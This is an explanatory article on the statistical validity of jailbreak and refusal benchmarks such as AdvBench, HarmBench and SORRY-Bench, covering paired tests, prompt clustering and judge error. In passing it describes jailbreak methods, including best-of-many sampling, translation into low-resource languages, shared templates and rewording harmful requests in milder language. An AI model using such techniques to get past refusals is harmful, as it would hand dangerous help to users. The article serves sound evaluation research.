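# Statistical validity of jailbreak and refusal benchmarks when harmful prompts cluster by domain

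## What a refusal benchmark measures and which requests it speaks for

A refusal benchmark is a fixed set of harmful requests that researchers send to a language model to count how often it answers when it should refuse. In a jailbreak benchmark, researchers also apply an attack, which is a change to the request or the model's settings meant to get past the refusal, and count the answers in the same way. AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench are public examples. Developers and outside evaluators use the counts to compare models, check whether an update has weakened a model's refusals, and rank attacks.

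In a benchmark run, each prompt goes to the model under a stated configuration, which includes the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's text) and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is). A judge marks each response 1 for refusal bypass, meaning that the model answered a harmful request it should have refused, and 0 otherwise. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or a second language model with written scoring instructions. The attack success rate is the average of the marks over all prompts.

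The name "attack success rate" is slightly misleading, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, because the rate is normally a share of requests, not attempts. A researcher who makes many attempts at each request, and counts the request as a success if any attempt works, will get a higher rate from the same model than one who tries each request once.

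### Two conditions on the same 200 prompts

Most questions about refusal involve comparing two models, or one model before and after an update. The two sides, condition A and condition B, receive the same prompts. The paired difference for a prompt is its outcome under B minus its outcome under A. It equals 1 if the prompt bypassed refusal only under B, −1 if it did so only under A, and 0 if the two outcomes agree.

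A hypothetical benchmark has 200 harmful prompts from ten domains, which are subject areas of harm such as fraud, cybercrime or weapons. The model gives one response to each prompt under each condition.

| | Answered under B | Refused under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered under A | 20 | 17 | 37 |
| Refused under A | 39 | 124 | 163 |
| Total | 59 | 141 | 200 |

The pooled rate, averaged over all prompts regardless of domain, is 37/200 = 18.5% under A and 59/200 = 29.5% under B, so B looks worse by 11 percentage points.

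A different set of 200 prompts would have produced a somewhat different gap. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation, as the standard deviation of the estimate over imagined repetitions of the study. For paired data, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, divides the standard deviation of the paired differences by the square root of the number of prompts. Here the result is 3.7 points, so a 95% confidence interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from about 4 to 18 points. Ignoring the pairing and combining the standard errors of the two separate rates would give 4.2 points. Pairing lowers the standard error because prompts answered under one condition tend to be answered under the other, and this shared variation cancels in the difference. The reduction is modest here because the outcomes correlate at only about 0.26.

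McNemar's test, which takes its name from the psychologist Quinn McNemar, reaches a verdict from the 56 prompts on which the conditions disagree. If A and B did not differ, each of those prompts would be as likely to fall on one side as on the other, like the toss of a fair coin. For 56 fair tosses the gap between the two counts has variance 56, so the test statistic is

(39 − 17)² / (39 + 17) = 484 / 56 = 8.64.

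A chi-squared statistic of 8.64 with one degree of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.003. This is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the conditions did not differ, not the probability that they are equal. If the true gap were 11 points and the conditions disagreed as often as they do here, a test on 200 independent prompts would have a roughly 85% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% threshold. This chance is called the test's power.

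McNemar's test assumes that the 56 disagreements are independent, but harmful prompts often come in clusters, groups whose outcomes tend to move together. A cluster may be a domain or a request family, which is a set of prompts that ask for nearly the same thing in different words or from the same template. The intra-cluster correlation, written ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts from the same cluster. Clustering does no harm when ρ = 0, but when ρ = 1 all the prompts in a cluster share one outcome and amount to a single observation. For a comparison, the relevant ρ is the correlation between paired differences. Suppose the 56 disagreements came in groups of four rewordings that always moved together. The table of results would be the same, but there would be only about 14 independent disagreements, so the statistic would fall to a quarter of its value, 2.16, and the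 p-value would rise to about 0.14.

### Three claims from one table

The claim that condition B produces more refusal bypass than condition A can apply to these exact 200 prompts, to new prompts from the same ten domains in the same shares, or to harmful requests more widely, including requests from domains outside the benchmark. A standard error describes how the result would vary over repetitions, so the analyst has to decide what a repetition would change, and that depends on which of these claims they are making.

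When a claim covers only these 200 prompts, the prompts are fixed. Chouldechova and colleagues would call the result, 59 requests answered under B and 37 under A, a descriptive statement, and it needs no test. It becomes an inference only when someone expects the same model to behave this way on a rerun, because a model with a nonzero temperature may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Miller splits the score on a question into the average score the model would get on that question and a random part that belongs to the particular answer. The variance of the scores is then the variance of those averages across questions plus the mean variance of the random parts. Only the random part matters for a claim about these exact prompts.

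Clustering by subject does not undermine the narrow claim that B is worse on this particular list, provided that each response comes from a separate call to the model. Let a be the chance that the model answers a given prompt under A, and b the chance under B. The variance of that prompt's paired difference is a(1 − a) + b(1 − b). McNemar's denominator counts disagreements, and the expected number of disagreements on the prompt is a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). The second expression is larger by (a − b)², which is never negative. The test is therefore, if anything, conservative, and p ≈ 0.003 is fair evidence for the narrow claim, though few people run a benchmark just to compare results on its own prompts.

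A claim about new prompts requires a population that the benchmark's prompts were drawn from. Miller assumes the questions are a random draw from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. Sampling error then includes variation from the choice of questions as well as variation in the answers to each question, so repeating the questions can't remove all of it. In Miller's worked case, where scores are 0 or 1 and difficulty is spread evenly across that range, taking two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average by a third. More repeats can cut it by at most two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

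The supposition needs care with harmful prompts because benchmark authors write them, collect them or generate them from templates, and rarely draw them at random. An analyst can instead ask how the same authors would have made a second benchmark. If they would have kept the ten domains and written new prompts in each, the domains are fixed and the prompts vary. If they would also have reworded each new idea five times, the request family is the unit that varies, and an analysis that counts each rewording separately understates the error.

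For requests from unsampled domains, the choice of the ten domains becomes a source of error too. Suppose for simplicity that the domains are equal in size and contain no request families. The variance of the average paired difference is then

(variance between domains) / 10 + (variance within domains) / 200.

A claim about new prompts from the same ten domains involves only the term divided by 200. A claim that extends beyond those domains also involves the term divided by 10, which does not shrink when more prompts are added from the same ten domains. "Between domains" here means how much the effect of switching from A to B varies across domains. The between-domain term is zero if B adds the same 11 points in every domain, even if the domains differ enormously in how often the model refuses.

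The psychologist Herbert Clark named this problem in 1973 in "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Experimenters would test a sample of people on a sample of words, treat only the people as a sample, and then draw a conclusion about language. On his research page, *Common ground, grounding, and collaboration*, Clark describes the resulting claims as "not just false but often wildly exaggerated". In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson used simulations to show that tests that allowed for only one of the two kinds of sampling could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. But the corrected tests were very conservative when the items differed little from one another.

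According to Schuurman (2011), Raaijmakers and co-authors replied to Clark in 1999 that much of the bias arises when each condition has its own items, because one condition may happen to get the easier words. Matching or counterbalancing the items removes most of that bias. A paired benchmark uses the same prompts in both conditions, so its items are perfectly matched and easy prompts can't favour B. But the difference between conditions can still vary across prompts. If B weakens refusals for fraud but not for weapons, the average gap depends on how many fraud prompts the benchmark includes.

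### When the list of domains is complete

An evaluator may object that none of this applies to the domains in a benchmark built on a closed list. For example, a company's usage policy might name ten prohibited areas, all of which the benchmark covers. Nobody sampled the areas, so their choice adds no sampling error and needs no adjustment.

The objection has good support in econometrics. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) reject the common view that correlated outcomes within groups are by themselves a reason to adjust. Their simplest case is the average of a variable over a random sample from a population divided into regions. Even when outcomes correlate strongly within regions, the ordinary standard error is correct, and adjusting it for clustering makes the interval too wide, "possibly by a wide margin". A paired difference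 on a refusal benchmark is a variable of this kind. The paper's other reason for clustering, that an experimenter assigned whole groups to one treatment, does not apply because every prompt receives both conditions.

Standard errors can differ widely depending on whether they account for clustering. Abadie and colleagues regressed log earnings on college attendance using census data on 2,632,838 people. The usual standard error was 0.0012, while the standard error clustered by state was 0.0269. Because the data covered every state, they argued for a figure near 0.0035.

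In an earlier version of the paper, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) simulated a population of ten million units in 100 equal clusters. The treatment effect was −1 in half of the clusters and +1 in the other half, so the true average was zero. They then drew 1% of the units at random, 10,000 times over. The 95% intervals based on the ordinary standard error, 0.007, contained the true average 95% of the time. Those based on the clustered standard error, 0.051, contained it every time. If the 100 clusters had been a random draw from 1,000, the clustered standard error would have been right and the ordinary one wrong. An analyst can't distinguish these two situations from the sample, and has to know from outside the data whether the population of interest contains clusters that the sample lacks.

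A sample may also include only a fraction q of the clusters of interest. Abadie and colleagues show that the correct variance is then q times the variance that applies when every cluster is present, plus (1 − q) times the clustered variance. The same weighting works for an average of paired differences. To see how much it matters, suppose that the 200 prompts are still divided equally among the domains and that the true effect of B varies across domains with a standard deviation of 20 points.

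| Domains the claim covers | Standard error of the 11-point gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The ten in the benchmark | 3.4 points | 4 to 18 |
| Twelve | 4.3 points | 3 to 19 |
| Forty | 6.4 points | −2 to 24 |
| A very large number | 7.2 points | −3 to 25 |

The counts are the same in every row, but they support the result only for a claim about ten or twelve domains, not for one about forty. If anything, the intervals in the lower rows are too narrow, because the theory behind them assumes a large number of sampled clusters and there are only ten.

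So the objection holds when the claim stops at the list, every domain on the list has prompts, and the prompts within each domain are independent draws from the requests that the claim concerns. A compliance check against a written policy can meet the first two conditions fairly easily, but the third is harder to meet. If all the fraud prompts come from one template, the template is a sampled cluster inside a fixed domain, and the prompts aren't independent even though the list of domains is complete. The pooled gap of 11 points also depends on the benchmark's mix of domains, and a mix closer to what users send could have a different gap.

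The objection fails when the list only gives examples of harms. Many lists contain the headings that seemed important to whoever wrote them, and another person would have chosen different ones. Concluding from tests on such a list that one model is "safer" is a claim about domains that were not sampled, so the standard error should include the variation between domains.

### Errors that no significance test repairs

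Everything above assumes that a mark of 1 means the same thing under A and B. If it does not, a larger sample or a better standard error only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues require two attack success rates to estimate comparable quantities, and each to estimate its own accurately, before anyone draws a conclusion from the difference between them.

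Published comparisons fail on both counts. In one case, a new attack method scored 89% and an established one 31% on the same model. The established method was given one response per request. The new one was given 392, and a request counted as a success if the most promising response succeeded. If a model answers a request only 1% of the time, the probability of at least one answer in 392 independent tries is 0.98. The two rates measure different things, and a tiny p-value for the difference would not make them comparable.

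A benchmark can also include prompts that are not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten prompts on political activities in a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts. Complying with one of them would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, but seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. A high compliance rate on those ten is therefore poor evidence of unsafe behaviour.

Benchmark results also depend on how responses are judged. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight attack methods against three small open-weight models on 50 requests and scored the results in three ways. Translating the requests into low-resource languages ranked first under keyword matching, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, with 144 of 150 cases (96.0%). The same method ranked last, with 4 of 150 (2.7%),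 when the judge was a language model that also rated how specific and convincing the answer was. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 50 of the final responses from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The study did not repeat the full experiment and claims no statistical significance, but sampling error is not a plausible explanation for a gap of 93 points. Its reversals concern attack methods, and the same model had the highest overall rate under all three scoring procedures.

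A judge can also produce misleading results when its overall accuracy is fairly high. The expected measured attack success rate is the true rate times the share of real bypasses that the judge flags, plus the share of responses that are not bypasses times the rate at which the judge wrongly flags them. Chouldechova and colleagues construct two systems with the same true rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The expected measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each system.

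The same arithmetic can reproduce the 200-prompt example almost exactly. Suppose that under both conditions the true rate of refusal bypass is 15% and the judge catches 90% of real bypasses. If the judge wrongly flags 6% of the other responses under A and 19% under B, perhaps because the model writes longer refusals under B and discusses the topic before declining, the expected rates of flagged responses are 18.6% and 29.7%. McNemar's test would then correctly detect a difference in the judge's marks between A and B, although the model refuses equally often under both.

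## Finding clusters and overlap in a set of harmful prompts

The p-value in the 200-prompt example was about 0.003 with independent disagreements and about 0.14 with groups of four. The counts alone can't show which case applies, so an analyst has to read the prompts, find out where they came from, and decide which ones belong together.

### Why two prompts share an outcome

Exact duplicates are the tightest clusters. They often appear when someone combines two lists that share prompts. The model has the same chance of answering each copy, so a second copy adds some information about the randomness in its responses but none about how it treats other requests.

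A request family is a looser cluster because its prompts word the same request differently. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) deliberately includes such families. It rewrites each of 440 base prompts in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, persuasive framings and translations, adding 8,800 prompts. A score over all 9,240 prompts still covers only 440 distinct requests.

Results on prompts that ask for very different things can be correlated if the prompts share a jailbreak template. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) tried one popular hand-written template on 100 harmful requests. It was effective against Vicuna, an open model, but failed on every request against Llama 2 and the GPT models. They think OpenAI had probably patched its models against that template. If so, the 100 refusals from a GPT model share one cause and amount to little more than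 a single observation about the template.

Prompts that share only a domain usually form the loosest clusters, but a model can still respond the same way to a whole domain. Xie and colleagues tested more than 50 models. All but a handful refused most harassment-related requests. Most answered requests for legal advice, and only Gemini 1.5 Flash consistently refused them. If Gemini 1.5 Flash were compared with a model that answered them, the ten legal-advice prompts would tend to have the same paired difference, even though each is a different request.

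Researchers also copy prompts from one benchmark into another, which creates clusters that span datasets. A model that refuses a request in AdvBench will probably refuse the same request in JailbreakBench, so the two refusals are not independent observations.

Some clusters have no visible common feature. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) attributes correlated outcomes to shared failure modes as well as similar meaning. For example, a malware request and a tax-fraud request may both get through because they are written in a language in which the model rarely refuses.

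### How researchers assembled five public benchmarks

Most of the figures below come from the papers that introduced the benchmarks: *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) for AdvBench, *HarmBench* (2024), *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), and the papers by Chao and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Harmful prompts | Domains | Origin of the prompts |
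|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | No fixed number per domain | Output of one language model, based on 50 hand-written examples |
| HarmBench | 510, of which 400 are text only | 7 subject categories, crossed with 4 types of request | Standard requests follow AdvBench and a 2023 competition |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 6, with at least 50 prompts each | Partly hand-written, partly from language models |
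| JailbreakBench | 100 | 10, with 10 prompts each | 18 from AdvBench, 27 from HarmBench or the 2023 competition, 55 new |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | 44, with 10 prompts each | Ten earlier datasets, plus new prompts |

AdvBench probably contains request families because of how it was generated. Its creators wrote 50 example requests. In each round, they gave an uncensored language model five of these, drawn at random, and asked for ten new ones. Producing 520 prompts this way takes about 52 rounds, so each example appears in about five rounds. Many prompts therefore descend from the same few examples, and the procedure doesn't control how many prompts each domain receives. Every AdvBench request is also phrased as an instruction, as Xie and colleagues point out, and this shared style may affect refusal.

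HarmBench's 400 text prompts consist of 200 standard requests, 100 about copyright and 100 "contextual" requests that come with background text. Because a quarter of the prompts concern copyright, the pooled rate doesn't measure only dangerous assistance.

Each StrongREJECT category has at least 50 prompts, so none can have more than 63. Its creators checked that the prompts were distinct and that leading models of the time refused them, so a low attack success rate on the plain prompts partly reflects this selection.

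Chao and colleagues took the categories of *JailbreakBench* from OpenAI's usage policies. They criticize many existing datasets for containing duplicates and say they made sure each of their 100 requests was unique. This claim applies only within the benchmark, since 45 of the requests come from other sources.

SORRY-Bench has the most elaborate scheme of domains. Xie and colleagues combined the categories of earlier benchmarks and split the broad ones, dividing "illegal activities" into categories such as fraud and animal-related crimes. They used GPT-4 to sort the prompts of ten earlier datasets into the new categories. Four of the researchers then read the prompts that did not fit any category and revised the scheme until all four were satisfied.

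The sorting showed that the earlier datasets together had many prompts on system intrusion, fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes, with about three times as many on fraud as on self-harm. Xie and colleagues argue that a benchmark should test all categories equally, because a failure in a neglected category can be as severe as one in a popular category. Narrow categories also let users leave out topics they consider acceptable, such as legal advice.

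This is a good argument for covering every category, but a weaker one for giving every category the same weight in an overall score. Xie and colleagues assert that the consequences are equally severe without measuring them. Equal weights also depend on how the categories are defined, since splitting fraud into three categories of ten prompts would triple its share of the benchmark. Balancing the categories also doesn't make the prompts independent, because ten prompts on one topic can still share an outcome.

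### Grouping the prompts

An analyst with a new set of prompts should first standardise capitalisation, spacing and punctuation, then remove exact duplicates. They should record how many copies they removed from each domain, because removing them changes the domain's weight in the pooled rate.

The next source of information is the record of how the prompts were made. A record of which base request or template a prompt came from is better evidence than any similarity score. Many embedding models would fail to connect an English request with its Tamil translation, but in SORRY-Bench the connection is known because Xie and colleagues made the translation.

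For the remaining prompts, the analyst computes a similarity for every pair. One method, TF-IDF, represents a text by the words in it and gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. Another uses an embedding, a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings receive similar lists. Either way, each prompt becomes a vector, and the usual measure is the cosine similarity of two vectors x and y,

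cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

which equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The analyst then chooses a threshold above which two prompts count as related, and a rule for forming groups from related pairs. Suppose three requests for fake charity appeals have similarities of 0.93 for the first and second, 0.91 for the second and third, and 0.84 for the first and third. At a threshold of 0.95 they form three groups, and at 0.92 they form two. At 0.90 the number of groups depends on the rule. If a prompt can join a group by being related to any one member, all three form one group, because the second prompt is related to both of the others. If every pair in a group must pass the threshold, there are two groups. The first rule can produce long chains in which the prompts at either end have little in common.

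In AdvBench, the share of prompts counted as duplicates depends heavily on the similarity threshold. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) compared all pairs of the 520 prompts and counted a prompt as duplicated if at least one other prompt passed the threshold. The share was just over 11% at a threshold of 0.99, over 45% at 0.95, and about 89% at 0.85. These shares limit the possible number of clusters but don't determine it, because the duplicated prompts could form many pairs or one huge group.

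| Similarity threshold | Prompts with a near-duplicate | Prompts without one | Possible number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 57 | about 463 | 464 to 491 |
| 0.95 | about 234 | about 286 | 287 to 403 |
| 0.85 | about 463 | about 57 | 58 to 288 |

The same file could contain almost 500 clusters or fewer than 300, depending on the threshold the analyst picks. Golchin and Wetter acknowledge that there is no generally accepted threshold. A threshold from one study also doesn't carry over to a study with a different embedding model, because the models spread texts out differently. If the threshold is too high, related prompts remain in separate clusters and the standard error will usually be too small. Setting it too low groups unrelated prompts together, which leaves fewer clusters to learn from.

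Someone therefore has to read the groups. The most useful to read are the largest ones and the pairs just above and below the threshold. For each pair, the reader can judge whether the second prompt is a new idea or another version of the first. Stock phrases can inflate the similarity score between requests for quite different harms. Golchin and Wetter found that phrases such as "step-by-step instructions" and "without getting caught" recur throughout AdvBench and HarmBench. The readers should not see the model's responses.

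Comparing the groups with the published domain labels can reveal further mistakes. Most request families should fall within one domain, so a family that spans several may indicate a wrong label or a template applied to many subjects. The labels also reflect choices. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) started from a benchmark with 19 categories, dropped two that had only 18 and 26 prompts, and merged five others into related ones, which left 12. It merged them because some categories had too few prompts for its method, and one merger put self-harm under hate speech. An analyst who needs clusters with similar refusal behaviour might well keep those two apart, since a developer could easily treat a user at risk differently from a user who wants to insult someone.

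Some prompts belong to several clusters. Each HarmBench prompt has a subject category and a type, so results on a contextual request about chemical weapons may correlate with results on other chemical weapons requests and on other contextual requests. JailbreakBench prompts can similarly be grouped by both original dataset and category. Chao and colleagues found that attacks often succeeded less on their 55 new requests than on the borrowed ones, and they think the likely cause is the uneven mix of sources across categories.

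When prompts have two labels, the analyst can keep both and use a method that accepts two groupings. Merging all prompts that share any label doesn't work, because the shared labels soon connect the whole benchmark into one cluster. If the analyst can use only one grouping, it should be the one whose groups would change in the repetition of the study they have in mind. For a claim about new requests in the same ten domains, the analyst should group by request family.

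The analyst should fix the grouping before seeing any outcomes, because otherwise they could try different thresholds until they got the p-value they wanted. To do this, they save a file that assigns every prompt to a family and a domain, along with the embedding model version, the threshold, the joining rule and any manual changes. When two thresholds seem equally reasonable, they can name one in advance as the main choice and the other as a check.

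Suppose this procedure finds no exact duplicates among the 200 prompts and groups them into 50 request families, each within one domain, with an average of four prompts per family.

### Three measurements that seem to disagree

Published figures on how similar benchmark prompts are to one another range from high to low, but the three cited here measure different things. Golchin and Wetter's figures suggest that AdvBench contains many near-copies. Llewellyn and colleagues report moderate clustering in HarmBench, with values between 0.61 and 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 means no clustering. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an average similarity of only 0.18 to 0.19 for benchmark prompts.

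Llewellyn and colleagues used the Hopkins statistic, which compares two sets of distances between embeddings. It takes a random sample of m prompts and scatters m artificial points uniformly over the same region. For each sampled prompt, w is the distance to the nearest other prompt. For each artificial point, u is the distance to the nearest prompt. The statistic is

H = Σu / (Σu + Σw).

If the prompts were scattered at random, the two sums would be about equal and H would be near 0.5. If they formed tight clusters, each prompt would have a close neighbour while most artificial points would be far from any prompt, so H would approach 1.

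| HarmBench subset | Prompts | Hopkins statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 0.609 |
| Standard | 200 | 0.632 |
| Contextual | 100 | 0.662 |

A value of 0.632 means that the artificial points were on average about 1.7 times as far from the nearest prompt as the prompts were from each other. For comparison, four sets of attack prompts from Garak, a tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities, had values between 0.73 and 0.88.

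The statistic is evidence that the prompts are not scattered uniformly, but it does not give the number of clusters or the intra-cluster correlation. Even a varied set of texts may score above 0.5, because real sentences occupy a small part of an embedding space with hundreds of dimensions, and uniformly scattered points will often be far from all of them. All 15 sets that Llewellyn and colleagues examined scored above 0.6, including general knowledge and mathematics benchmarks. The HarmBench copyright prompts had the lowest value, yet the study's plots show them in well-separated groups. The statistic uses only nearest neighbours, so well-separated groups can have a low value if the prompts within each group are loosely packed.

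Golchin and Wetter measured the share of prompts in each benchmark that had at least one near-duplicate. As a baseline, they used an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At a threshold of 0.85, about 89% of AdvBench prompts had a near-duplicate, compared with just over 6% of the mathematics problems. HarmBench had a much lower share than AdvBench, at 16%, but its GSM8K sample had only 3.5%.

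The order is reversed on the Hopkins statistic, where GSM8K scores 0.707, higher than any HarmBench subset. Both results can be correct, because mathematics problems may lie fairly close together compared with random points, which raises H, without being close enough to pass a fixed threshold of 0.85. Llewellyn and colleagues also used all 8,792 problems, while Golchin and Wetter used a small sample, in which near-duplicates are less likely to appear together. The share above a threshold is more relevant for finding request families.

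Kaur's figure of 0.19 is the average similarity over pairs of prompts, which near-copies hardly affect. A set of 520 prompts has 134,940 pairs. If 234 of the prompts came as 117 pairs of near-copies, those pairs would make up less than 0.1% of the total and raise the average by less than 0.001. The average could therefore be 0.19 even if almost half of the prompts had a near-copy. Both studies used the same embedding model, so the choice of embedding does not explain the gap between Kaur's result and the Hopkins values.

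Average similarity is more useful as a measure of how narrow a benchmark is. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 questions that real users had put to chatbots. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity of about 0.055 to the users' questions and were more than three times as similar to one another. This is consistent with the benchmarks sharing a subject and style. But Kaur notes that the comparison covers only ordinary use, so the benchmarks could still resemble what real attackers send.

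### What a merger of five benchmarks left in place

Researchers often pool several benchmarks to get a larger sample. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) combined 200 prompts from HarmBench, 520 from AdvBench, 440 from SORRY-Bench, 313 from StrongREJECT and 500 from OR-Bench, a benchmark of borderline requests that tests whether models refuse too much. Removing prompts that appeared in more than one benchmark reduced the total by 27 (1.4%), from 1,973 to 1,946.

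The merged set must still contain near-copies, so the small number of prompts removed in the merger is not evidence that the five benchmarks barely overlap. By Golchin and Wetter's count, at least 58 AdvBench prompts have an almost exact copy within AdvBench. Keeping one prompt from each group of copies would remove at least 29 prompts, more than the merger removed from all five benchmarks together. The remaining near-copies were not necessarily a problem for Yamaguchi and colleagues, who were studying at what point in its reasoning a model decides to refuse, but a standard error that treated the 1,946 prompts as independent would be too small.

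Borrowed prompts are hard to recognise once edited. Xie and colleagues found that only 26 of the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts, or 5.9%, were identical to prompts in the datasets they drew on. But they had rephrased prompts so that all were instructions, so a question from an older dataset no longer matches its source word for word. They also measured word overlap and concluded that a substantial proportion of the prompts were new or significantly altered. The altered ones may still belong to the same request family as the originals. Golchin and Wetter describe both SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT as derivatives of AdvBench and HarmBench.

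Kaur instead measures the distance between whole benchmarks. AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from ordinary user questions, or further, yet Kaur describes the region they cover as partly redundant. The distances alone neither support nor rule out that description, because two benchmarks can differ on average and still share dozens of requests. To find shared requests, an analyst has to run the grouping procedure on the merged set, so that a family can include prompts from several benchmarks. The analyst also has to relabel the prompts under a single scheme of domains, since one benchmark has six domains and another has 44.

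### Why similar wording is only a proxy

The standard error depends on whether outcomes are correlated, and similar wording is only an indirect sign that they are. Golchin and Wetter treat each group of near-duplicates as one harmful intent, for which a single response from the model is enough. This amounts to assuming that ρ = 1 within a group. They also say that the duplicates make models look safer than they are, which would follow only if models refused the duplicated requests more often than the rest. Duplicates of a request that models tend to answer would make models look less safe.

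The assumption is reasonable for prompts that differ by a word or two, but not for all prompts with the same intent. In the main experiment of the same study, Golchin and Wetter rewrote AdvBench prompts in less alarming language while trying to preserve their meaning. The average attack success rate across their models rose from 3.86% to 87.54%. Xie and colleagues also found that refusal rates varied significantly across their 20 kinds of rewording. A request family can therefore contain both prompts that a model reliably refuses and prompts that it reliably answers.

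Even identical prompts can have different outcomes. Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the same prompts several times on four reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. For one request about identity theft, picked because its results varied so much, a small DeepSeek model produced five chains of reasoning. All the responses that followed two of the chains complied fully, and all those that followed the other three refused. Across all prompts, this model's scores for repeated responses to the same prompt had an average standard deviation of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the average was only 0.045. An exact duplicate of a prompt would therefore add almost no information to a test of GPT-OSS-20B but a little to a test of the DeepSeek model. Because the intra-cluster correlation depends on the model as well as on the prompts,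 an analyst can't look up a single value for a benchmark and apply it to every model.

Outcomes can also move together without affecting a comparison. Suppose the model always complies with a family of four rewordings under both A and B. The paired differences are all zero, so this family adds nothing to the gap between the conditions. In another family, B may weaken the refusal of all four prompts at once, which produces four differences of 1 from a single cause. The text of the prompts is the same under A and B, so no similarity score can distinguish these families. The analyst has to use wording and origin to decide which prompts' outcomes might move together, and then estimate from the paired differences how strongly they do.

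## Error rates, effective sample size and power under clustering

The loss of precision from clustering depends on cluster size and on how strongly outcomes within a cluster correlate. Suppose a benchmark has G clusters of m prompts each, so n = Gm prompts in total. Each prompt contributes one observation, either its outcome under one condition or its paired difference. Every observation has variance σ², two observations from the same cluster have correlation ρ, and observations from different clusters are independent.

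The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. There are n variances of size σ². Each prompt shares its cluster with m − 1 others, so n(m − 1) ordered pairs have covariance ρσ², and all other pairs have covariance zero. Therefore

Var(sum) = nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ² = nσ² [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

Var(average) = (σ² / n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

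If the prompts were independent, the variance would be σ²/n. The factor in brackets is the design effect. The effective sample size is n divided by the design effect. It equals n when ρ = 0 and falls to G, the number of clusters, when ρ = 1.

For ten domains of 20 prompts and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the 200 prompts are equivalent to about 103 independent ones. A standard error that ignores the domains is too small by a factor of √1.95, or about 1.40. A test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis of no difference when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. With the wrong standard error, that threshold is only 1.96/1.40 = 1.40 true standard errors from zero. The test's false-positive rate is therefore about 16% instead of 5%, assuming the estimate is normally distributed.

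| 200 prompts in | ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 families of 4 | 0.05 | 1.15 | 174 | 7% |
| 50 families of 4 | 0.30 | 1.90 | 105 | 16% |
| 10 domains of 20 | 0.01 | 1.19 | 168 | 7% |
| 10 domains of 20 | 0.05 | 1.95 | 103 | 16% |
| 10 domains of 20 | 0.15 | 3.85 | 52 | 32% |

Large clusters of weakly correlated prompts can inflate variance as much as small clusters of strongly correlated ones. The design effect reaches 2 when ρ = 1/(m − 1), which is 0.33 for families of four but only 0.05 for domains of 20. These figures assume clusters of equal size, and unequal sizes usually increase the design effect.

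Simulations give false-positive rates similar to those from the formula above. Kahan and Morris (2013), in *Assessing potential sources of clustering in individually randomised trials*, simulated clinical trials in which the treatment had no effect and each therapist saw patients from only one treatment group. Therapists had 10 or 20 patients on average. An analysis that ignored clustering by therapist produced false positives in 13.6% of trials when ρ was 0.05 and in 21.5% when ρ was 0.10. The formula, averaged over the two cluster sizes, predicts 13.2% and 20.2%.

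In the 200-prompt example, if the ten domains are equal in size and ρ = 0.05 for the paired differences, the McNemar statistic falls from 8.64 to 8.64/1.95 = 4.43, and the p-value rises from 0.003 to about 0.035. The 95% interval for the 11-point gap widens from 4–18 points to roughly 1–21 points. This correction applies to claims that extend beyond the ten domains. For claims about new prompts from the same domains, the clusters are the 50 request families, and ρ measures how much more alike two prompts from one family are than two prompts from the same domain.

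### The correlation that matters in a comparison

The ρ of the paired differences, which is the one a comparison needs, can be very different from the ρ of the outcomes under either condition. Let a domain's rate of refusal bypass be a under condition A and a + e under condition B. Subtracting one from the other removes a and leaves e, so only variation in e across domains makes the paired differences correlate:

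ρ = (variance of e across domains) / (variance of the paired differences).

Differences in difficulty between domains therefore cancel, but an unusual gap does not. If most domains have a gap of 11 points, a fraud domain that goes from 20% to 51% has a gap of 31 points, which is 20 points larger than in most domains.

Even a small ρ can mean that the true gap varies a lot across domains. If the paired differences have variance 0.25, ρ = 0.05 means that the true gap has a standard deviation across domains of √(0.05 × 0.25) ≈ 0.11, or 11 points. If the average gap is also 11 points and the gaps are normally distributed, B would be no worse than A in about one domain in six.

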